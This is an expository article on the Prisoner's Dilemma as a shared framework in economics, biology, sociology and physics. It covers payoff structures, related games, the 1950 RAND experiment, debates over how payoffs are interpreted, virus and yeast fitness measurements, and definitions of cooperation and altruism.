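# The Prisoner's Dilemma as a shared framework for studying cooperation in biology, economics, sociology and physics

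## The game and how four fields came to use it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military, devised the game in 1950. Economists, biologists, sociologists and physicists have since used it to study cooperation, as have psychologists, political scientists and philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), a 2025 Google Scholar search for the game's name returned 62,000 results.

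Researchers in these fields often use the same four numbers. In an economist's experiment the numbers are usually sums of money. In a biologist's model they stand for offspring, and in a physicist's simulation they may only set how likely one site on a grid is to copy its neighbour. A theorem about the numbers holds in every field, but whether a finding about cooperation also applies in another field depends on what researchers in each field mean by the numbers and by "cooperation".

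### The payoff table

Each player chooses one of two moves, "cooperate" or "defect", without knowing the other's choice. The table below shows the four possible outcomes. One player ("Row") chooses the row and the other ("Column") chooses the column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
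| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the "temptation" (here 5). Two cooperators each get R, the "reward" (3). Two defectors each get P, the "punishment" (1), although neither player punishes the other. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the "sucker's payoff" (0). A symmetric two-player game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S.

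Row does better by defecting, whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. In game theory, this means that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating. Column faces the same numbers and has the same reason to defect. If both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

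The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for defecting works even if each player knows only their own payoffs and does not assume that the other is rational. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so the reasoning would be the same if the temptation payoff were 500 instead of 5.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation falls from 1 to 0. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and here both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Economists therefore call mutual defection *Pareto inefficient*, meaning that at least one player prefers another outcome that makes nobody worse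 off.

Authors vary the definition in two ways that matter later. Some allow ties between payoffs. If P equals S, a player facing a defector does equally well by cooperating or defecting, so defection is never worse than cooperation but only sometimes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma, and one of the best-known models in the physics literature uses such payoffs. Others add a condition for repeated play, T + S < 2R, which also appears in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by physicists. Without this condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With the numbers in the table, taking turns brings each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If the temptation were 7, taking turns would bring 3.5, and it would no longer be obvious which pattern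 of play should count as cooperation.

### Close relatives of the game

Biologists and physicists often use a simpler version, the donation game, which has two parameters instead of four. A cooperator loses an amount c and gives the partner a benefit b, where b > c > 0. A defector loses nothing and gives nothing. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gains 3 and loses nothing, so T = b = 3. Two cooperators each gain 3 and lose 1, so R = b − c = 2. Two defectors gain and lose nothing, so P = 0. A cooperator who meets a defector loses 1 and gains nothing, so S = −c = −1. Since 3 > 2 > 0 > −1, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

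The donation game is a special case, though, and not all results about it extend to other Prisoner's Dilemmas. A player who defects in it saves exactly c, whatever the partner does. In the first table, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no choice of b and c can reproduce those payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example with the donation structure. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Handing over a cap then costs the giver 1 and brings the receiver 3. The payoffs are those of the donation game above plus 1, the value of the cap each player starts with. Any exchange of goods has this form if nothing stops a party from taking the other's goods and keeping their own.

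Changing the order of the payoffs gives different games. If R and T trade places in the first table, the reward for mutual cooperation becomes 5 and the temptation 3. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, and defecting is still the best reply to a defector. This game is called a stag hunt, after an example in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. The game has two equilibria in which the players make the same move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players do better under mutual cooperation.

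If P and S swap values instead, mutual defection yields 0 and cooperating with a defector yields 1. Each player now does best by doing the opposite of the other. This is the snowdrift game, also called Chicken or Hawk–Dove. In it, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each prefers to sit in the car while the other shovels, but would rather shovel alone than be stuck overnight.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
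|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Defect | Cooperate |

The social psychologist Chester Insko, in the encyclopedia entry *Prisoner's Dilemma (Psychology)*, separates two motives for defecting, which help to distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Greed is the wish to gain more, and fear is the wish to lose less if the other player defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a player grounds for both, greed because T exceeds R and fear because P exceeds S. In the stag hunt only fear remains, so a player who trusts the other has no reason to defect. In the snowdrift game only greed remains. An observer who sees two people or animals fail to cooperate cannot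 tell from that alone which game they are in, and a remedy for one game may not work in another. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, for example, but in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma it only makes the partner easier to exploit.

In the repeated (or iterated) game, the same two players meet repeatedly and can base each move on what happened before. After each round, the game continues with a continuation probability δ, which biologists often write as w. Some versions last for a fixed number of rounds instead.

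In a public goods game, several players each decide whether to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. If the multiplier is greater than one but less than the number of players, each unit paid in returns more than one unit to the group but less than one to the player who paid it.

With two players, this is the donation game again. Suppose each has 4 dollars to contribute and the multiplier is 1.5. A single contribution of 4 dollars grows to 6, and each player receives 3, so the contributor loses 1 and the other gains 3. With more players the structure is the same, but each person has less at stake. *The Commons Dilemma Game*, a paper on an experimental game for groups, gives the example of a device that reduces pollution. A person who does not buy the device keeps all the money saved, while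 everybody shares the harm equally. One more purchase makes no appreciable difference whatever the others do, yet everyone would prefer that everyone bought the device. Researchers use the term social dilemma for any situation in which individually advantageous choices leave everyone worse off than joint restraint would.

### The experiment at RAND

The game began as a test of Nash's idea. John Nash defined his equilibrium in work around 1950, when he was a doctoral student at Princeton. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the two RAND mathematicians, wanted to know whether people would in fact end up there, and they looked for a game in which doing so would be expensive. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play it a hundred times in succession. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reprints the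 payoffs, which were in pennies and were not symmetric. With the moves relabelled, they were these:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defecting is the dominant strategy for both players. A hundred rounds of mutual defection would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, while a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. Roth reports that the players made 40 and 65 cents. Insko reports that one player cooperated in 68 rounds and the other in 78, and both defected in only 14. They must therefore have both cooperated in 60 rounds, and the payoffs over all 100 rounds then add up to exactly 40 and 65 cents. Rosser (2013) repeats a second-hand story that the mathematician tried cooperating first, Alchian was slow to respond, and the cooperation broke down just before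 the end.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not generally play Nash equilibria. They preferred a "split-the-difference" principle, which Flood proposed adding to the existing theory of bargaining in *Some Experimental Games* (1958). Nash replied, in a comment that Flood printed with the results, that the players had played "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate dilemmas, so each could respond to what the other had done. Constant defection was strictly still the only equilibrium. But it was very nearly an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defected and then defect forever, and it would be an exact one if the game had no known end. Nash proposed rotating the partners and keeping their choices secret until the end, which would remove the interaction between rounds. He also wrote that "one would have thought them more rational",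 because the two players were so bad at collecting the available money.

Nash's criticism was sound, and later experimenters routinely rotated partners. The first result from the Prisoner's Dilemma came from a single pair of players in the repeated game, so it is only weak evidence of what people do when they meet once.

A few months later, Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor, had to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford and made up a story about prisoners. In a common version, the police hold two burglars in separate cells without enough evidence for a serious conviction. The prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both stay silent, each serves one year on a minor charge, and if both confess, each serves two. Staying silent counts as cooperation with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defection.

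Tucker's handout of May 1950 was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", though many accounts also credit him with the name "prisoner's dilemma". Rasmusen (2005) traced the handout's history by writing to Tucker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first printed use of "prisoner's dilemma" to a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Raiffa had come to the same game independently at about the time of the RAND experiment, and he later remarked that economists had probably long known that dominant strategies could lead to inefficient results. Nash's dissertation includes a game with this structure as the second of six examples, without special emphasis.

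### How the game spread

Economists asked whether rational people with their own aims would fail to reach a result that all of them preferred, and what would have to change for them to reach it. In a companion entry to Insko's, the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf introduce the game as a setting in which individuals "rationally fail to cooperate". Psychologists using the same game studied why people chose as they did. By 1960 the two groups' experiments already differed in technique, and Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a RAND paper, traced the main differences to the two fields' separate interests. The largest early body of evidence came from Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah at the University of Michigan, who had pairs of students play hundreds of rounds with varying payoffs and published the results as a book in 1965.

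Sociologists came to the game through the older problem of social order, which is how people with conflicting interests maintain arrangements that benefit them all. Many-player versions were often more useful for studying this problem than the original game, and sociologists focused on the players' social context, such as norms, group membership and lasting ties.

Biologists came to the Prisoner's Dilemma while trying to explain why natural selection had not eliminated helping. An animal that helps another to its own detriment should leave fewer offspring than one that accepts help and gives none. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers modelled how selection can work against "cheaters" who do not return help, and applied the model to fish that clean other fish, birds' warning calls and humans. He noted that two individuals with repeated chances to help each other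 are in the same position as players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod then joined the two lines of work. His *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports a tournament in which computer programs submitted by game theorists played the repeated game against one another. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports a second tournament, with 62 entrants. The same simple reciprocating rule won both. In 1981 Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton published a paper in *Science* that treated the programs' scores as reproductive success. The repeated game then became a standard model in biology.

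Physicists were the last of the four groups to take up the game. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May, both working in theoretical biology, placed players without memory on a square grid, where each played only its neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Cooperators survived in clusters. In 1998 the physicists György Szabó and Csaba Tőke added an element of chance to the copying. They could then study the disappearance of cooperators with the methods physicists use for phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron. They wanted to know how simple rules of contact and imitation produce the state of a whole population, and at what point a small change in those rules tips the population from one state to another. Interest in that question has grown quickly, and many who work on it learned the game as a set of payoffs, without its history. *Seventy-five years later,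 the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom* (2026), an article in a physics journal, recounts the prison story for physicists who may not have heard it.

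## What the payoffs measure: preferences, money or offspring

The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 make a Prisoner's Dilemma only if they measure whatever determines the players' behaviour. An experimenter who offers two people these amounts in dollars knows what each outcome pays, but not how much the players care about each other's earnings or about keeping their word. If they do care, their preferences may not form a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the dollar amounts do. A biologist who counts offspring can ignore motives, but has to make sure that the count covers everything that affects reproduction.

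### Utility and revealed preference

Economists usually treat the payoffs in a game as utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences over the outcomes. Utility is neither money nor pleasure. The economist Ken Binmore, a firm defender of the standard analysis, explains in *Game Theory* (2007) how to build a utility scale by a method that the mathematician John von Neumann invented. The method assigns 100 to the best outcome that Alice is likely to encounter and 0 to the worst. Alice then chooses between a date with Bob and a lottery ticket whose only prizes are those two outcomes. If she starts to prefer the ticket when its chance of the best outcome reaches 75 per cent, the date is worth 75 units to her. The scale measures how much risk she will take to get something, whatever her reasons for wanting it. Binmore points out in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that a player who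 maximises utility need not be selfish, because any consistent behaviour can be described as maximising utility.

On the *revealed-preference* reading, utilities only record choices. Binmore fills in the payoff table by asking what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve will cooperate, the analyst makes T larger than R. If he would also defect knowing that she will defect, the analyst makes P larger than S. Adam defects in both cases, so if he is consistent he will also defect without knowing Eve's move. The analyst assigned defection the higher payoff because Adam would defect, so the payoff does not explain his choice. If a person cooperates, the payoffs in the table were wrong and the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game "trivial".

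The philosopher Aki Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts that all motives belong in the payoffs and that rational players defect, but he denies that choices in a game can define its payoffs. Adam never chooses between the outcomes worth T and R, because Eve's move also decides which outcome occurs. When Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move, that is a different, hypothetical decision. In an example Lehtinen borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. Darcy's choices cannot reveal whether he would rather have her accept or refuse, because that choice is hers. Lehtinen therefore takes payoffs to represent preferences that the analyst has to assume or find out in some other way. On his view, cooperating in a real Prisoner's Dilemma would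 be irrational but logically possible.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to inferring people's preferences from their choices. In "Rational Fools" (1977) he distinguished sympathy from commitment. People who feel sympathy are worse off when others suffer, so they also benefit from helping. People who act from commitment keep a promise or follow a principle even though they expect to be worse off for it. Sen had already applied a similar idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1973. Two prisoners who would each prefer to confess may both stay silent because they follow a moral code, which leaves them better off, by their own preferences, than if both had confessed. An observer who inferred from their silence that they preferred not to confess would be wrong.

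According to Lehtinen, Binmore answers that the analyst should include sympathy and commitment in the payoffs when setting up the game. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, a critical history of game theory, argues that this cannot work for every motive, because payoffs are assigned to outcomes, and promising and fair play concern how a person brings an outcome about. Amadae imagines several prisoners who face the same prison sentences. A commando stays silent for the sake of honour, a team member asks what is best for the pair, and a third prisoner would stay silent if the partner were certain to do the same.

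An economist can reply by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that going free after breaking a promise is a different outcome from simply going free. This preserves the formal theory, but the analyst must know a prisoner's principles before filling in the payoff table. Binmore and Sen could agree about everything such a prisoner does and still disagree about whether the prisoner's silence shows a preference. Either way, the prison sentences alone do not determine which game the prisoners are playing.

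### The same money, three different games

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility formula for people who dislike inequality. A player's utility is their own money, minus α times the amount by which they are behind the other player or β times the amount by which they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α.

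Suppose that two such people play for 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection leave them equal, so those outcomes are still worth 3 and 1. A player who defects against a cooperator is 5 dollars ahead and gets a utility of 5 − 5β. The cooperator is 5 dollars behind and gets −5α. Defecting against a cooperator is better than cooperating only if 5 − 5β is more than 3, or β is below 0.4. When β is above 0.4, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. The best reply to a defector is still to defect, since 1 is more than −5α, so the game is now a stag hunt.

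A different kind of concern for others produces a different game. Suppose each player adds half of the partner's money to their own. Cooperating with a defector is then worth 2.5, which is half of the defector's 5 dollars, while mutual defection is worth only 1.5. This is a snowdrift game. If the players weighted the partner's money by more than two-thirds, cooperating would be best whatever the partner did.

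| What each player maximises | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Own money minus half of any inequality (α = β = 0.5) | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | −2.5 | Stag hunt |
| Own money plus half of the partner's | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Snowdrift game |

People who dislike inequality may still defect. With the payoffs in the second row, cooperating is better only for a player who is at least 87.5 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate. A player who knows that the partner cares only about money can predict that the partner will defect, and so will defect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is dominant for only one player and the other defects because of what they know about the first. An experimenter who sees two people defect therefore cannot conclude that both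 are selfish.

Binmore doubts that such formulas describe anything stable. In a passage that Lehtinen quotes, he writes that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in the one-shot game, but that their behaviour changes markedly with experience. A formula fitted to beginners would then fail to predict what the same people do later, let alone in other games. Binmore thinks the beginners may be unconsciously following a social norm that suits repeated dealings. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious norm is as much a psychological assumption as a dislike of inequality, so the revealed-preference view gives no reason to favour it. Binmore's point about prediction is stronger because experimenters can test it. If α and β measure a person's preferences, their values from one game should predict that person's choices in another.

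### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Behaviour can also change when the rules and the money stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 male Stanford students play seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for money prizes. They told half the players that it was the "Community Game" and the other half that it was the "Wall Street Game". Sixty-seven per cent cooperated in the Community Game, compared with 33 per cent in the Wall Street Game.

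The players' reputations did not help predict who would cooperate. Liberman and colleagues also ran the experiment in Hebrew with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions. In both experiments, the game's name affected both the first move and overall play far more than the people making the predictions had expected.

The first experiment was small. It also had no group playing under a neutral name, so the rates do not show whether "Community" made people more cooperative or "Wall Street" made them less so. Because the game lasted seven rounds, even a selfish player might have cooperated at first in the hope that the other player would do the same later. The experiment is better evidence that a name can change behaviour than that people cooperate when they have nothing to gain.

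Psychologists take from it that behaviour depends on how people interpret a situation, and that observers put too much weight on character. Sociologists have long made a related point with the phrase "definition of the situation", which goes back to W. I. Thomas in the 1920s. People act on their understanding of the situation they are in, and they can infer from its name which norms apply and what others are likely to do.

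The cooperation rates fit two economic explanations. The name may have changed what the players wanted, in which case the two groups were playing different games, or it may have changed only what they expected of each other. Expectations affect the best move in a stag hunt, but not in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. For a player with the inequality-averse payoffs in the table, the best move would change from defecting to cooperating if a friendly name raised the player's confidence that the partner would cooperate from 80 to 90 per cent.

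### Measuring payoffs in viruses and yeast

In biology the payoff is fitness, which is expected reproductive success or, in many models, the growth rate of a type. Microbes reproduce so quickly that biologists can measure their fitness directly.

In 1999 the biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao published the payoffs of a game between viruses called phi-6, which infect bacteria. When several of them enter the same cell, each can use the products that the others make. A virus that makes a lot of these products is in effect a cooperator, and one that makes fewer but takes a larger share is a defector.

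*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (2024), a review, describes the earlier experiment in which the defectors evolved. Turner and Chao kept three populations at five viruses per bacterium, so viruses usually shared a cell. They kept three others at one virus per 500 bacteria, so sharing was rare. After 250 generations, the crowded viruses had become better at competing inside shared cells.

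To find the payoffs, Turner and Chao mixed one of these crowded strains with its ancestor in different proportions, again at five viruses per cell. They set R, the fitness of the ancestor among its own kind, at 1. When the evolved strain was rare, it mostly shared cells with the ancestor, and its fitness was 1.99, which is T. Its advantage shrank as it became common, but even when it made up nearly the whole population, it reproduced 1.28 times as fast as the ancestor. Both types were then sharing cells mostly with defectors, so the ratio of P to S was 1.28.

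The researchers still needed to measure P or S separately. According to *Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook account, they let each type infect its own batch of bacteria and mixed the batches only afterwards, so each virus shared a cell only with its own type. Under these conditions the evolved strain had a fitness of 0.83, which is P. Dividing this by 1.28 gives 0.65 for S.

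| | Partner is the ancestor | Partner is the evolved strain |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of the ancestor | 1 | 0.65 |
| Fitness of the evolved strain | 1.99 | 0.83 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The evolved strain can spread at any frequency, even though a population of only that strain is 17 per cent less fit than the ancestor.

The table treats the viruses as if they met in pairs, although about five of them infected each cell. *Collective action in an RNA virus* uses the same data for a model of collective action instead. The payoffs in the table form a Prisoner's Dilemma but break the extra condition T + S < 2R, since T + S is 1.99 + 0.65 = 2.64 and 2R is 2. Universal cooperation is therefore not the best result for the group. If viruses with these payoffs met at random in pairs, average fitness would be highest with about 40 per cent defectors, at about 1.13, compared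 with 1 if all cooperated.

The payoffs can also change as the viruses evolve. In their follow-up, *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao let the ancestor evolve under strictly clonal conditions, which gave cooperation a chance to improve. They then tested the new cooperators against selfish viruses and predicted from the measurements that the two would coexist, as in a snowdrift game, where each type does better when it is rare.

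Jeff Gore and colleagues found a similar pattern in yeast in 2009, working in a physics laboratory at MIT. Yeast grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. If it has only sucrose, it can make an enzyme, invertase, to break it down. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013) explains that the reaction happens near the cell wall and that about 99 per cent of the resulting sugar drifts away to other cells. Making the enzyme also burdens the cell, so it looks like cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Gore and colleagues created a strain that did not make the enzyme and grew it with the producers. In most cases, both strains survived in a stable mixture.

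Producers and non-producers coexist because each type can spread when it is rare. Rare non-producers can spread only if T is larger than R, and rare producers only if S is larger than P, so the game is a snowdrift game.

The 1 per cent of the sugar that a producer keeps can be enough to cause this, if extra sugar helps a cell most when it has almost none. Suppose that growth equals the available sugar raised to the power 0.15, and that making the enzyme reduces growth by 0.025. Among producers, a producer gets all the sugar it can use and grows at 1 − 0.025 = 0.975, while a non-producer gets 99 per cent of that sugar and grows at 0.998. Among non-producers, a non-producer does not grow, while a lone producer has only its own 1 per cent and grows at 0.50 − 0.025, or about 0.48. If producers kept 20 per cent instead, a non-producer among them would grow at only 0.967, and making the enzyme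 would be the better strategy among both producers and non-producers. This fits the finding in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024), an experimental study of yeast.

As with the viruses, universal cooperation is not always best for the group. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues combined experiments with a mathematical model in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (2010) and found that a yeast population can do better with some non-producers.

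### When the game is not the only source of fitness

Researchers usually predict the course of such a contest with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, argue that biologists have applied it too widely. The equation assumes that types differ in reproduction only because of the game, so all types would have to grow at the same rate if each were rare and had nobody to interact with.

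Tarnita and Traulsen drop this assumption and start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species. These equations track the number of individuals of each type and not only their shares. Let n₁ be the number of cooperators and n₂ the number of defectors, in suitable units, and let g₁ and g₂ be their intrinsic growth rates, the rates at which they would grow without any interactions. In the paper's main example, the growth rates per individual are:

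- cooperators: g₁ − 3n₁ − 5n₂
- defectors: g₂ + n₁ − 4n₂

The four interaction terms are the payoffs. A defector gets T = 1 from each cooperator and P = −4 from each defector. A cooperator gets R = −3 from each cooperator and S = −5 from each defector. Three of the payoffs are negative because individuals compete for limited resources. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because T > R > P > S.

In the first case, both intrinsic growth rates are 1. A population of defectors grows until 1 − 4n₂ = 0, so it settles at n₂ = 0.25. A few cooperators who enter it have a growth rate of 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25, so they die out. Defectors who enter a population of cooperators spread. Cooperators therefore vanish, as the replicator equation predicts.

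Now raise the cooperators' intrinsic rate to 1.5 and leave everything else alone. The few cooperators among defectors now grow at 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, so they spread. The defectors can still invade a population of cooperators, and neither type eliminates the other. The numbers stop changing when both growth rates are zero:

- 1.5 − 3n₁ − 5n₂ = 0
- 1 + n₁ − 4n₂ = 0

The solution is n₁ = 1/17 and n₂ = 4.5/17, so cooperators make up about 18 per cent of the population. They survive whenever their intrinsic rate is more than 1.25 times the defectors' rate. If it is twice the defectors' rate, cooperators make up 37.5 per cent of the population.

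The reason is visible in the equation for the cooperators' share. Write x for that share, N for the total population, and f₁ and f₂ for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors from the game. Then:

rate of change of x = N x(1 − x) × [(g₁ − g₂)/N + f₁ − f₂]

If the intrinsic rates are equal, the first term in the square brackets is zero, which leaves the replicator equation apart from the factor N, which changes the speed but not the outcome. The first term also shrinks towards zero if the population grows without limit. In a limited population with unequal rates, the term remains, so the shares depend on the size of the population and no equation for the shares alone can describe what happens. In the example, cooperators at 18 per cent get 1.55 less from the game than defectors, and their higher intrinsic growth exactly offsets this difference.

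Tarnita and Traulsen conclude that the types in this example are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the interaction terms have the order of one. They would avoid the names "cooperator" and "defector", because these lead biologists to expect that cooperators will die out. An ecologist would see the pair as predator and prey, since defectors benefit from cooperators and harm them. They do not think that every puzzle about cooperation will disappear in this way, and they accept the replicator equation for some uses, including the study of human social behaviour.

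Tarnita and Traulsen's example proves that coexistence is possible, but only measurements can show how often unequal growth rates explain it. Their main real case is yeast. On sucrose alone, a rare producer has the 1 per cent of sugar that it keeps, and a rare non-producer has nothing, so the two have different intrinsic growth rates. Gore and colleagues counted this advantage as part of the game and found a snowdrift game. Tarnita and Traulsen count it as a difference between the types that exists without the game. Both accounts allow the strains to coexist. Counting only the burden of making the enzyme and the sugar that drifts away would make the game look like a Prisoner's Dilemma and leave the producers' survival unexplained. An experimenter makes much the same mistake by entering dollars in the payoff table and leaving out the players' other motives.

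### Comparing payoffs between individuals

Utility also differs from offspring in that one player's payoff can't be compared with another's. Like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, a utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by ten changes mutual cooperation to (30, 3) and mutual defection to (10, 1), but it doesn't change Row's preferences or the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of the inequalities that define the dilemma compares Row's payoffs with Column's. It still makes sense to say that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but not that Row gains more from it or that it produces the largest total.

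The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't include an exchange rate between the players' units, so an economist who wants to make such comparisons has to add one. Binmore uses a method from the economist John Harsanyi, which starts from people's ability to imagine being somebody else. If Eve can say whether she would rather be Adam in one situation or herself in another, and her answers are consistent enough, a single rate for trading his units against hers summarizes them. Binmore thinks people rely on such rates whenever they judge what is fair, but where the rates come from is a separate question.

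Fitness needs no such addition, because the offspring of different parents are members of the same population. If one type leaves ten times as many offspring, it takes over, so a biologist cannot multiply only one type's payoffs by ten. Turner and Chao could set the ancestor's fitness at 1 only because they measured all other fitnesses against it. The replicator equation, which compares each type's payoff with the average, also depends on a common unit, as do the physicists' models in which players copy a more successful neighbour. Money has a common unit too, so Fehr and Schmidt can subtract one player's earnings from another's, although a dollar may matter much more to a poor player than to a rich one.

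In the donation game, the meaning of the condition b > c depends on what the payoffs measure. If they are offspring or dollars, the condition means that each act of help produces more than it costs. If they are utilities, it means only that each player would accept the cost of helping in return for the partner's help.

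## What counts as cooperation and as altruism

In the donation game, a player who cooperates gives up an amount c so that the partner gains an amount b. Researchers in every field accept that description, but they use different criteria for calling a behaviour cooperation or altruism. Economists and physicists usually look only at the move. Evolutionary biologists ask how the behaviour affects reproduction and why natural selection favoured it, while psychologists ask what the actor wanted.

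### The biological definitions

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of this benefit. It defines altruism as behaviour that is costly to the actor and benefits another individual. Costs and benefits are lifetime changes in direct fitness, which comes from an individual's own offspring. Neither definition involves motives, so bacteria can be altruistic.

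The definitions build on a classification by William Hamilton, who sorted social behaviours by their effects on the two parties:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Biologists had used several words for behaviour that benefits both parties, including "mutualism" and "cooperation". West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" because ecologists already use "mutualism" for cooperation between species. They also wanted "cooperation" to cover altruism as well. In cooperatively breeding species, some adults help to raise young that are not their own. How much the helpers gain from this is a major question, so researchers need a word for the behaviour that does not assume an answer.

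Cooperation in this sense includes all altruism but only some mutually beneficial behaviour. An elephant produces dung to get rid of waste, and dung beetles use the dung. Both gain, but the benefit to beetles is not why natural selection favoured the elephant's behaviour, so West and colleagues do not call it cooperation.

A behaviour is not altruistic just because it immediately harms the actor. Some male spiders and mantises let the female eat them during or just after mating. Clavien and Chapuisat (2013), in *Altruism across disciplines*, point out that such a male is not an altruist if he leaves more offspring this way, as he may when food is scarce and he has little chance of finding another mate. An actor that has fewer offspring than its neighbours is not necessarily an altruist either, because it still gains from the behaviour if it would have had even fewer without it.

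Hamilton's table is hard to apply to populations that cannot grow, because every additional survivor takes a place from another individual. An act that helps some must then harm others by the same total amount. If biologists counted all these effects, they could not tell altruism from spite. Krupp, in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, counts only the primary effects, those on the actor and its immediate recipients, and leaves out the later changes in competition. For example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases iron-collecting molecules that its neighbours can use and toxins that harm them. If both lower the producer's lifetime fitness, releasing the iron-collecting molecules is altruism and releasing the toxins is spite. The distinction is useful because biologists expect the two behaviours to evolve under different conditions.

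Not all biologists follow West and colleagues. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, also counts as altruism acts that benefit the recipient at no cost to the actor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, biologists typically call a trait with any cost to the individual "altruistic" or, equivalently, "cooperative", even if the individual has no net loss of fitness.

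### A move, a contribution or a shared plan

In experimental economics and in physics, "cooperate" usually names a move in a game. A participant who presses the cooperate button by mistake has still cooperated. In a physicist's simulation, a cooperator is a site on the grid that earns R or S, depending on its neighbour's move, where a defector would earn T or P. Observers can therefore count cooperators without knowing anyone's motives or evolutionary history. Whether the move helps anyone depends entirely on the payoffs.

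Sociologists often use "cooperation" to mean contributing to a collective good, such as a strike or a clean neighbourhood. A public goods game models this more closely than a two-player game does. A worker who joins a strike only because colleagues would otherwise shun her still cooperates in this sense, although her reasons matter to a sociologist who wants to explain the strike.

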